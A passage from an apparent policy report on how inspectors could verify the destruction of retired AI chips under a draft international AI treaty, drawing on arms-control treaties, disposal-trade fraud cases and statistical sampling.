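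A state couldn't bring in an empty hull and claim credit for a tank. The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing* reductions required each tank to arrive with its hull, turret and main gun. To destroy it by cutting, a crew

- removed the turret
- welded or cut the breech, the rear part of the gun where the shell goes in
- cut through the barrel within 10 centimetres of the breech ring
- cut one of the pivots that hold the gun in the turret
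- cut two large sections out of the rim on which the turret sits
- cut away the parts of the hull that hold the final drives, which turn the tracks.

Each cut to the tank ruined something that a repair workshop would need. The tank no longer counted toward the state's total once the crew had finished and the state had reported the destruction. Other states had the right to send inspectors to the reduction site.

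The *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the CFE Treaty explains that states could not keep a part listed for destruction, such as a turret, to build new equipment, but could reuse unlisted parts. The salvage ban in the draft AI treaty could work the same way, with the processor package as the listed part.

The CFE Treaty also exempted from its ceilings equipment that a state had taken out of service but not yet scrapped. But Article IX allowed each state no more than eight sites for such equipment and limited the amount to 1% of the state's holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. Of the 250, no more than 200 could be tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery.

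The CFE Treaty's allowance for retired equipment awaiting disposal spared armies from reporting every delay in scrapping as a breach, and 200 old vehicles would hardly have changed a war between blocs with tens of thousands. The same allowance is riskier for chips, because 250 A100s, coincidentally the same number as in the CFE allowance, could reach the draft AI treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. The CFE allowance also applied to each state, so the total under a worldwide version would grow with the number of members. Keeping retired chips on the register until they are destroyed, as Scher and colleagues propose, avoids the problem, though owners would then need secure storage for chips awaiting destruction.

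By the deadline in November 1995, the CFE states had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 items, but some states had not finished. Belarus stopped work that year, saying that it would rather sell its surplus tanks than destroy them at high cost, and that it expected Western money. It resumed in October after assurances from the German foreign minister and a first delivery of technical aid, too late to meet the deadline. Before signing, the Soviet Union had also moved a great deal of equipment east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. Owners of AI chips would also be tempted to sell them or move them out of the area an agreement covered, and chips are easier to ship and sell than military equipment.

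### Chemical weapons and the plants that made them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the closest supervision of any of these agreements. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check weapons on arrival at a destruction plant and stay while the plant destroys them. Instruments on site record what goes through the plant.

A chemical weapon counts as destroyed once the operator has made the munition permanently unusable and has converted the chemical, in an "essentially irreversible" way, into something unsuitable for weapons. States may choose their own process, but they may not dump the chemicals in water, bury them or burn them in open pits.

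Under these rules, eight declared possessors destroyed about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline under the convention. So continuous monitoring works at industrial scale, but destruction can take much longer than planned. The delays came mainly from local opposition to the destruction plants and from the work of building them to handle nerve agent safely, which is far harder than shredding circuit boards.

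The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require a state to declare chemical weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977, as long as they stay buried, or dumped at sea before 1985. The negotiators presumably judged that digging up every old burial site was not worth the expense. A chip agreement may need a similar cut-off date for accelerators that owners scrapped before it took effect, since nobody will have kept the fragments.

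States had to shut down their chemical weapons production plants and then destroy them or, with permission, convert them to civilian use. A converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian factory. As with closed nuclear facilities, the test is how much work it would take to restart weapons production. Inspectors can return for ten years after the OPCW certifies a conversion. Fourteen states declared 97 production plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23.

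Like the missile inspectors, the OPCW could miss weapons that a state had not declared. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons it declared. In April 2017 sarin, a nerve agent, killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, which it denied. The OPCW had been reporting gaps in Syria's declaration for years.

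### What Iraq could not prove

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq handed over some of them, but in the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of the rest, along with much of the paperwork. It didn't tell inspectors about the destroyed missiles and chemical munitions until March 1992, and until 1995 it denied that it had made biological weapons.

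The inspectors then had to reconstruct the destruction from the remains in the ground, and how much they could establish depended on what Iraq had destroyed.

Missiles were the easiest to check because inspectors knew the total: the Soviet Union had supplied 819 Scud-type missiles. Iraq said it had blown up 85 of them on its own. Inspectors dug up the remains and could account for 83, which left two of the 819 unaccounted for.

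The destruction of bombs was harder to verify. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents at Al Aziziyah. Inspectors returned in early 2003, and their excavations there brought the number they could account for to 128.

Inspectors had almost nothing to count when they tried to verify the destruction of Iraq's bulk liquid anthrax. Iraq declared that it had produced about 8,500 litres and poured it away in 1991. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Security Council in January 2003 that there was "no convincing evidence" of the destruction. Iraq offered to measure the traces in the soil, but Blix answered in March that even if this produced a quantity, the result would be open to interpretation.

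The United States and its allies invaded that month, citing the missing material as a reason. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the Americans had set up to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Nobody had believed Iraq when it said so, in large part because of its long record of lying to inspectors. But by 2003 Iraq could not have proved the claim even with full cooperation, because it had destroyed the evidence along with the weapons.

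The inspectors recovered evidence only from solid objects that they could compare with a known total. An owner who shredded accelerators without witnesses might be able to provide similar evidence if the boards' serial number plates survived and the manufacturer's sales records were complete. An owner who sent them to a smelter would have the same problem Iraq had with its anthrax, because no fragments would remain and inspectors could not tell whether the chips had been destroyed or sold.

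### Certificates from the disposal trade

In the electronics trade, some contractors have charged for destroying goods and then passed them on, whereas Iraq had destroyed most of what it claimed to have destroyed.

Apple sued the Canadian recycler GEEP in Ontario in January 2020. Apple alleged that it had sent GEEP about 532,000 iPhones, 25,700 iPads and 19,300 watches for destruction between 2015 and 2017. It said it then checked and found that 18% of them, or nearly 104,000 devices, were still connecting to mobile networks. GEEP denied wrongdoing and said that three employees had stolen the devices for their own profit. Apple replied that the three were senior managers.

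The 18% figure is Apple's claim in a lawsuit and shouldn't be used as a failure rate for recyclers in general. If Apple's count is right, the true share was probably higher, because devices that had no mobile connection or were sold for parts would not have shown up on a network.

In September 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Morgan Stanley's wealth management arm had hired a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of thousands of data centre servers and hard drives. The company sold equipment to a third party, and some of it ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on it. The bank found out in 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say that he had bought some of the drives and could read them.

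The bank recovered some devices, but the SEC said it had not recovered the vast majority. A separate check of equipment from branch offices found 42 servers missing. Morgan Stanley paid a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The servers evidently still worked, or they would have been hard to sell, but nobody had reason to check because the SEC's concern was the personal data of about 15 million customers.

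The Basel Action Network, which campaigns against exports of electronic waste, hid 200 trackers in printers and monitors and handed the devices in to recyclers across the United States. It reported in 2016 that about a third had gone abroad, mostly to Hong Kong. Its trackers also helped expose Total Reclaim, a Seattle recycler that had promised to process screens safely in the United States. The company's two owners admitted to fraud over the export of more than 3,700 tonnes of screens, and in 2019 a judge sentenced each to 28 months in prison.

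The network didn't choose its recyclers at random, and its equipment was broken and nearly worthless. Recyclers exported it to avoid the cost of processing it, and workers in Hong Kong took it apart. The one-third figure is therefore not an estimate of how many working accelerators would escape destruction. The motive to divert them would be much stronger, since a used A100 is worth about $2,500.

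These diversions came to light because Apple's phones connected to networks, a buyer emailed the bank, and trackers reported their positions. Paperwork exposed none of them. An accelerator in a private server room may give its former owner no sign that it is still in use. If 18% of the 9,600 A100s that Core 4 offered on eBay were reported as shredded but kept intact, the remaining chips, about 1,730 of them, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under eight weeks.

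### Supervision was not the only difference

The contrast between the treaty programmes and the disposal trade is only rough evidence that inspectors make destruction reliable and that trust doesn't. Failures in the disposal trade are known because someone caught them, and the many contractors who do shred what they promise don't make the news. The motives also differed. The United States and the Soviet Union had each decided to give up the missiles, each wanted the other to see it happen, and neither could have sold the missiles on the open market. A recycler can gain by selling equipment it was hired to destroy, and its customer often doesn't check.

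The Belarusian tanks are a useful middle case. They had resale value, and Belarus would have preferred to sell them. The reductions stalled until it received help with the cost, a problem that inspectors alone would not have solved.

The most obvious difference between chips and weapons is their number. The INF parties destroyed about 900 missiles a year. If the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips left service evenly over eight years, 2.5 million would have to be destroyed each year, nearly 3,000 times as many. American inspection teams often had about ten members, and one American escort officer planned for visits of about ten days. If that was typical, the 129 American teams spent around seven inspector-days on each Soviet missile. At that rate, Core 4's accelerators would occupy about 300 inspectors for a year.

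Nobody would need to work at that rate, however, because a single chip matters far less than a missile. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads, so inspectors had to account for every missile. Someone trying to reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a year would have to divert about 250 of the 9,600 A100s and leave substitutes in their place. Checking 88 chips at random would give a 90% chance of detecting the substitution, according to the sampling formula Baker uses for inspections. The CFE and chemical programmes, which covered tens of thousands of vehicles and tonnes of agent, are closer in scale than the missile treaties and probably make better models.

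However, the small size of chips makes cheating easier. States relied on satellites to verify a large share of START eliminations, because satellites could see an open silo or a bomber without its tail. Satellites cannot see whether a die is cracked, so the equivalent checks on chips would need a person or a camera in the room. Small leaks could also add up if one buyer collected the chips. Limiting leaks to 250 out of 2.5 million chips a year would mean a rate of one in 10,000, which is far stricter than any sample from a single lot can guarantee.

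Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than it looks. The INF Treaty let Soviet inspectors live beside a rocket plant in Utah owned by the Hercules company and monitor what left it for up to 13 years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors routinely visit commercial chemical plants that have never made a weapon. In both cases, a government agreed to inspections and required the companies to allow them. No treaty has yet tried to supervise thousands of owners, brokers and repair shops that buy and sell the controlled item every day.

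These systems also took time to build. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before risking them on long-range ones. Chip verification could follow the same order, starting with broken accelerators from a few large data centres, whose owners lose little by letting an inspector watch the chips being shredded.

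## How inspectors could verify that chips were destroyed

Suppose a cloud company wants to destroy 10,000 retired H100s and close their entries in the register. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips could reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so other countries will want proof that they were destroyed. The draft's annex on destruction is still unwritten. An inspectorate could fill it with proposals by Baker and methods from arms control, though nobody has yet tried them on chips.

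### From the declaration to the closed entry

The company first sends the inspectorate a declaration listing each chip's model, serial number and location, whether it works, and the place, date and method of its destruction. A dishonest company might list working chips as broken, because inspectors can't expect a broken chip to pass a test. The declaration should therefore be final, and inspectors should choose which chips to examine only after receiving it.

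Inspectors then match the list to the register. Every serial number must appear only once and must belong to an open entry at that site, which catches invented numbers and numbers from chips that have already left. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database of each chip's serial number, past owners, declared use and transfers, which would make this check easy. Existing American records would not be enough because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, export records show how many chips a customer has received over the years but not how many are on site now. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also asks for serial numbers only "where available", and inspectors can count chips without serial numbers but can't match them to the register.

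The next step is to check that the hardware matches its labels. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly replaced servers that had already gone to China with replicas that didn't work but had manufacturer labels and serial number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for tampered labels, test whether equipment works, and check the company's representatives against names it submitted beforehand.

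To test the chips, inspectors pick a random sample, plug them into their own server and run a calculation whose answer and normal running time they know. A dummy can't do the calculation, and a cheaper chip with an H100's label would take too long. The server should have no outside connection, because a dummy could otherwise pass by forwarding the calculation to a real H100 elsewhere.

Chips that the company has declared broken are harder to check. Inspectors can take off the heat sink and confirm that an H100 package is underneath, but they can't easily tell the company's own dead chip from a dead chip it bought to substitute for a working one. They can also compare the number of chips declared broken with normal failure rates. Staff on the Delta supercomputer replaced about 0.8% of its H100s a year, so inspectors would have reason to ask for an explanation if a company declared 2,000 of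 its 10,000 chips broken.

The chips then travel to the shredder in sealed crates. A thief could swap a crate on the way, so inspectors photograph the numbered seals at departure and arrival, and Baker suggests cameras, GPS trackers and security for the vehicles. Remote location checks, which measure how quickly a chip responds to a server, don't work in transit because an unplugged chip can't respond. Bringing a mobile shredder to the data centre would avoid the journey.

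The main risk at the shredder is that workers remove the processor packages beforehand and feed in only the boards. If ten workers each take 20 minutes to remove a heat sink, the machine receives one accelerator every two minutes. That is slow enough for a camera to photograph the serial number and the exposed package on every board. Inspectors also need to look inside the machine before it starts and watch the exits from the room, in case someone takes chips off the belt after the camera has recorded them.

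Inspectors can tell from the fragments whether the destruction was complete. They sieve the fragments, send any large pieces through again, and check a few handfuls for silicon from processors and memory. Weighing the fragments adds little, because 17 missing accelerators would reduce the weight of a batch of about 20 tonnes by only 34 kg, and dummies of the right weight would hide even that difference.

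Finally, the inspectorate issues the certificate and closes the entries. A company that wrote its own certificate could add the serial numbers of chips it had kept, so the inspectorate should compile the list from the camera's records. If only 9,990 of 10,000 chips went through the machine, the certificate should cover only those, and the other ten entries should stay open.

### Which chip is it?

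Inspectors have to identify the chips before the shredding starts, because they can't tell from the fragments which entries to close. If they found afterwards that 17 of the boards had been dummies, they would know that 17 H100s were missing but not which ones.

Inspectors could use four kinds of identifier, and only the weakest works on a dead chip.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Works on a dead chip? | How it can fail |
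|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | The board | Yes | Someone copies the label or moves the processor to another board |
| Number read by software | The unit, as its firmware reports it | No | Altered firmware reports a false number |
| Secret key stored on the chip | The chip that holds the key | No | Someone extracts the key and puts it in another device |
| Fingerprint of the silicon | The processor itself | No | The fingerprint changes with age, or someone imitates it |

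To check a chip's identity, the inspector sends it a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key. The inspector then checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. A chip with only a copied label would fail this check. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well the key is protected, and they think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia didn't design the system built around these keys to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Such an attacker might extract a key with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams.

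That attack would be worthwhile only if the chip survived, since the owner wants to keep a working H100. A state might manage this for 100 chips, but a recycler who wants to resell them probably couldn't, so keys are more useful against theft than against a government.

A fingerprint depends on tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same design. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) found such differences by timing drawing tasks on separate parts of a graphics chip. Tee and Happel have a chip's computing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint. The inspector supplies a new random number each time to change the race, so a cheater can't replay an old answer.

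The experiment used 24 H200s, with ten runs for each of two random numbers. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so fingerprinting would add almost no time to a function test.

These tests were too small to rely on for a lot of 10,000 chips. In an honestly declared lot of that size, an error rate of 1.2% would misidentify 120 chips. Even the perfect score is statistically consistent with an error rate of 1.5%, or 150 chips. Finding the right match among 10,000 chips is also harder than among 24. Tee and Happel add that researchers still need to establish whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, at different temperatures and over a chip's life. For now, a mismatch is a good reason to examine a chip more closely but doesn't prove fraud.

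*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) measured a pattern of delays across a chip's computing units and found that it barely changed under heavy load. But the test covered only two chips, which were different models. The result therefore supports using such patterns to detect one model being passed off as another, but not to tell two H100s apart.

Tee and Happel would record fingerprints before sale, which is no longer possible for the millions of chips that owners already have. Inspectors could fingerprint those chips when adding them to the register, but a later match would show only that a chip is the same one they fingerprinted. If the owner had already swapped the chip, the register would contain the substitute's fingerprint.

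### How many chips to test

For a single inspection of one lot, Baker's sampling formula becomes

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

N is now the size of the lot, M is the number of substitutes in it, and p is still the chance of detection. With 100 substitutes among 10,000 chips, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 230 checks all miss them is 0.99²³⁰, or just under 10%.

| Substitutes among 10,000 H100s | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
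|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 44 |
| 100 | 230 | 459 |
| 80 | 287 | 574 |
| 17 | 1,354 | 2,707 |

The numbers 80 and 17 come from different readings of the draft treaty. About 80 H100s could reach the ban threshold within a year. Seventeen would need nearly five years, but they are one more than the 16 an owner may keep outside a declared facility. An inspectorate could therefore do only about 300 checks if it mainly wants to prevent banned training, but it needs about 1,350 if it wants to enforce the limit on unmonitored clusters.

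The formula assumes that an inspector might pick the same chip twice, which Baker calls slightly conservative. If inspectors set each chip aside after testing it, about 1,270 checks give them a 90% chance of finding at least one of 17 substitutes. If only one of the 10,000 chips were a substitute, they would have to test 9,000 for the same chance of finding it, so testing all of them would take little extra work.

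A less convenient assumption is that every check works. If a test recognises a substitute with probability q, the formula becomes

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − qM/N)

If a test misses half the substitutes, inspectors need about 460 checks instead of 230 when there are 100 substitutes. If substitutes always pass the test, q is zero and no number of checks will find them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a data centre for training frontier models needs a great many chips. This holds for a theft of 1,000 chips, which 22 checks would probably reveal, but not for an agreement under which a theft of just 17 chips matters.

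Sampling is more likely to catch an owner who steals repeatedly. Suppose a company takes 16 chips from each of ten lots of 10,000, so that no single theft exceeds the limit. With 230 checks per lot, inspectors have a 31% chance of noticing a given theft, but a 97% chance of noticing at least one of the ten. If ten different companies each did this once and sold to the same buyer, each company would have a 69% chance of avoiding detection.

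Inspectors can also check every chip automatically. While the chips are still in their servers, software can read all 10,000 identifiers and run a short speed test on all the chips at once. The scanner at the shredder can read every printed number. These checks cost little per chip and would reveal even one missing number. But the results might be false for all 10,000 chips if, for example, the owner has altered the software that reports them. In addition to these checks, inspectors should therefore test a random sample by hand on their own server to see whether they can trust the automatic results.

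A sample of any size describes the lot only at the time of testing. If inspectors test 1,354 chips on Monday and the owner swaps 100 others on Tuesday, Monday's results no longer describe the chips shredded on Wednesday. The owner could also remove tested chips, because inspectors have no reason to suspect chips that have just passed. Seals reduce this risk. A second random sample of 230 chips, taken from the opened crates beside the shredder, would have a 90% chance of detecting a swap of 100. If there is time for only one sample, inspectors should take it beside the shredder.

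### Baker's elimination facilities and waiting period

Baker's scheme allows AI chips of data-centre quality only in factories, data centres, storage sites, elimination facilities, and vehicles on time-limited journeys between them. An elimination facility destroys chips that nobody will use again, for instance to recycle their metals. Using a few permanent elimination sites would let an inspectorate learn their layout and install its own cameras, though chips would have to travel further.

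Baker worries that an owner could falsely report that chips have been melted. To guard against this, he proposes that inspectors be present while workers carry out specified elimination procedures, and that unattended surveillance equipment record the site. The same inspections would cover discarded chip-making machines.

Inspectors would also make random visits to data centres and storage sites. They would name a sample of identifiers, and the operator would have to produce those chips. An operator who had sold some chips might claim to have just shipped them, so Baker suggests making sites hold chips for a minimum time before sending them on. He also suggests short-notice visits, interviews and tips from insiders.

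As an alternative to watching the destruction, Baker suggests requiring owners to store chips long enough that they are obsolete or unusable by the time they are destroyed. Inspectors could still check the stored chips during the random visits. His list of measures that seem at least 90% likely to detect a violation includes the storage period but not the elimination inspections.

Under the draft treaty, a waiting period would be a poor substitute for having inspectors witness the destruction. After five years in storage, nearly all of the 10,000 H100s would probably still work as fast as before, so an owner who wanted to keep them would only have to wait until the inspections stopped. A waiting period makes more sense under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which these chips would take eight years to reach, or under an agreement that aims only to keep states from overtaking the leading developers.

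Baker presents this as a demonstration that methods with successful precedents could verify chip accounts, and calls it "not a policy suggestion". He doesn't specify which procedures would count as elimination or how inspectors would confirm that the chips arriving were genuine. His random checks of identifiers would partly address the problem of confirming that chips are genuine if inspectors also did them at the elimination facility.

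### Witnesses and secrets

For training runs above 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Having inspectors from both countries would also suit the destruction of a large lot, since neither government would have to trust the other's report. The inspections would be affordable. Destroying the 10,000 accelerators at 30 an hour would take about 42 eight-hour days, and two inspectors at an assumed $1,500 a day each would cost about $125,000, or $12.50 per accelerator.

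Small lots can't support that. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could inspect exports for the American government, though no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor whom the owner chooses and pays has an incentive to be lenient, so the inspectorate should assign the auditors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that countries with little regulatory capacity may need outside money or technical help.

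Video is cheaper still, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it as less effective than on-site inspection, because an owner can stage a scene or feed the camera synthetic images. A verifier could also pick chips at random and tell the customer to send them in at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly as on-site inspection, although nobody uses it for export controls yet. For example, a university with 40 old accelerators could post three of them to a laboratory before taking the rest to a collection point.

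Workers at the site are potential witnesses too. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little preparation, but that their value depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are. Keeping 100 accelerators out of a shredder might take a driver and two technicians, a group small enough to keep a secret. Interviews can therefore support the physical checks but shouldn't replace them.

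Owners will worry about what inspectors might learn. Harack and colleagues consider the trade-off between the openness required for verification and states' security to be the main political obstacle to some agreements. The problem is much smaller for destruction than for monitoring live training, because inspectors don't need to see any model, data or code. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents once the power has been off for a while, and the owner can remove disk drives before inspectors arrive.

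Inspections could still expose some of the owner's secrets. A company may store settings in a chip's firmware, label racks with customers' names, or use chips of its own design that it doesn't sell, as Google did with its early TPUs. Testing chips in a separate hall would keep inspectors away from racks still in use. Inspectors could also examine fragments on site instead of taking samples away, and the owner could review the test program before it ran. The automatic test inside the data centre is more intrusive because it runs on the owner's servers while they are still connected. An owner who refused it would have to let inspectors test a larger sample by hand.

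### Closing a whole data centre

When a company closes a site, inspectors need to know that no chips remain there and that none left unrecorded. They can start with a balance:

missing = received − transferred − returned to the manufacturer − destroyed − still on site

Suppose a data centre received 42,000 H100s over its life. It sent 31,500 to other registered sites, returned 300 under warranty, and shredded the last 10,000 under supervision. If the building is now empty, 200 chips are missing, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months. They may have vanished years before the final shredding, even if that was done flawlessly. Inspectors should confirm each transfer with the recipient and each return with the manufacturer, since the company could have invented either.

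Inspectors would also need to search the building. In Baker's inspections for undeclared items, they would count the chips in the server rooms, check rooms that supposedly contain none, and compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms. They would watch the exits during the search, because staff could move chips from an unsearched room to one that inspectors had already cleared. Spare accelerators in storerooms would be easy to overlook.

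Under the draft treaty, if a chip factory closes or changes its use, the inspectorate oversees the process, and monitoring stops once the work is satisfactory. The same rule would suit data centres, with cameras staying until the site's chip accounts are settled. The owner could keep the building, but its power supply and cooling would still suit AI chips, so inspectors should visit if a new tenant brings in servers.

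### Chips destroyed before the register existed

A register would start with some chips unaccounted for, because owners have been scrapping accelerators for years without witnesses. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chip makers, server builders and distributors. Subtracting the chips that owners register, and those whose destruction they can document, from the total sold gives the number unaccounted for.

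The number of chips that are gone without proof could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Nobody has counted how many of the 20.2 million no longer exist. If 1% no longer exist, about 200,000 chips would be gone without proof.

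The register could have a third status for chips that an owner claims to have destroyed but has no proof. Without it, inspectors would have to either accept owners' word, which would give anyone with hidden chips an easy excuse, or reject it, which would leave honest companies under permanent suspicion for throwing away broken hardware when no rule forbade it. Those companies couldn't prove their case, just as Iraq couldn't prove that it had poured away its anthrax. Entries with the third status would stay open, but the owner would have no duty to produce the chips. A surviving serial number plate, a warranty record or a recycler's itemised invoice would count in the owner's favour, though an invoice alone shouldn't close an entry, because some recyclers have resold goods they had promised to destroy.

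Inspectors could also check whether the claimed losses are plausible. At Delta's replacement rate, a company that bought 10,000 H100s three years ago would have lost about 250, so a claim of 2,000 would deserve an investigation. But 250 working H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months, so a company could commit a serious violation while reporting an ordinary loss rate. The inspectorate would have to look for these chips by other means, such as intelligence and black market monitoring.

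A deadline for declaring past losses would help. The draft gives states 120 days to submit their first register, and owners could declare those losses in the same period without penalty. A company later found with chips it had declared destroyed would then have no innocent explanation.

Governments should start buying back broken chips at the same time. A cheating owner would need other dead accelerators to pass off as its own, and convincing substitutes would be harder to find if governments had already bought the ones in storerooms and repair shops.
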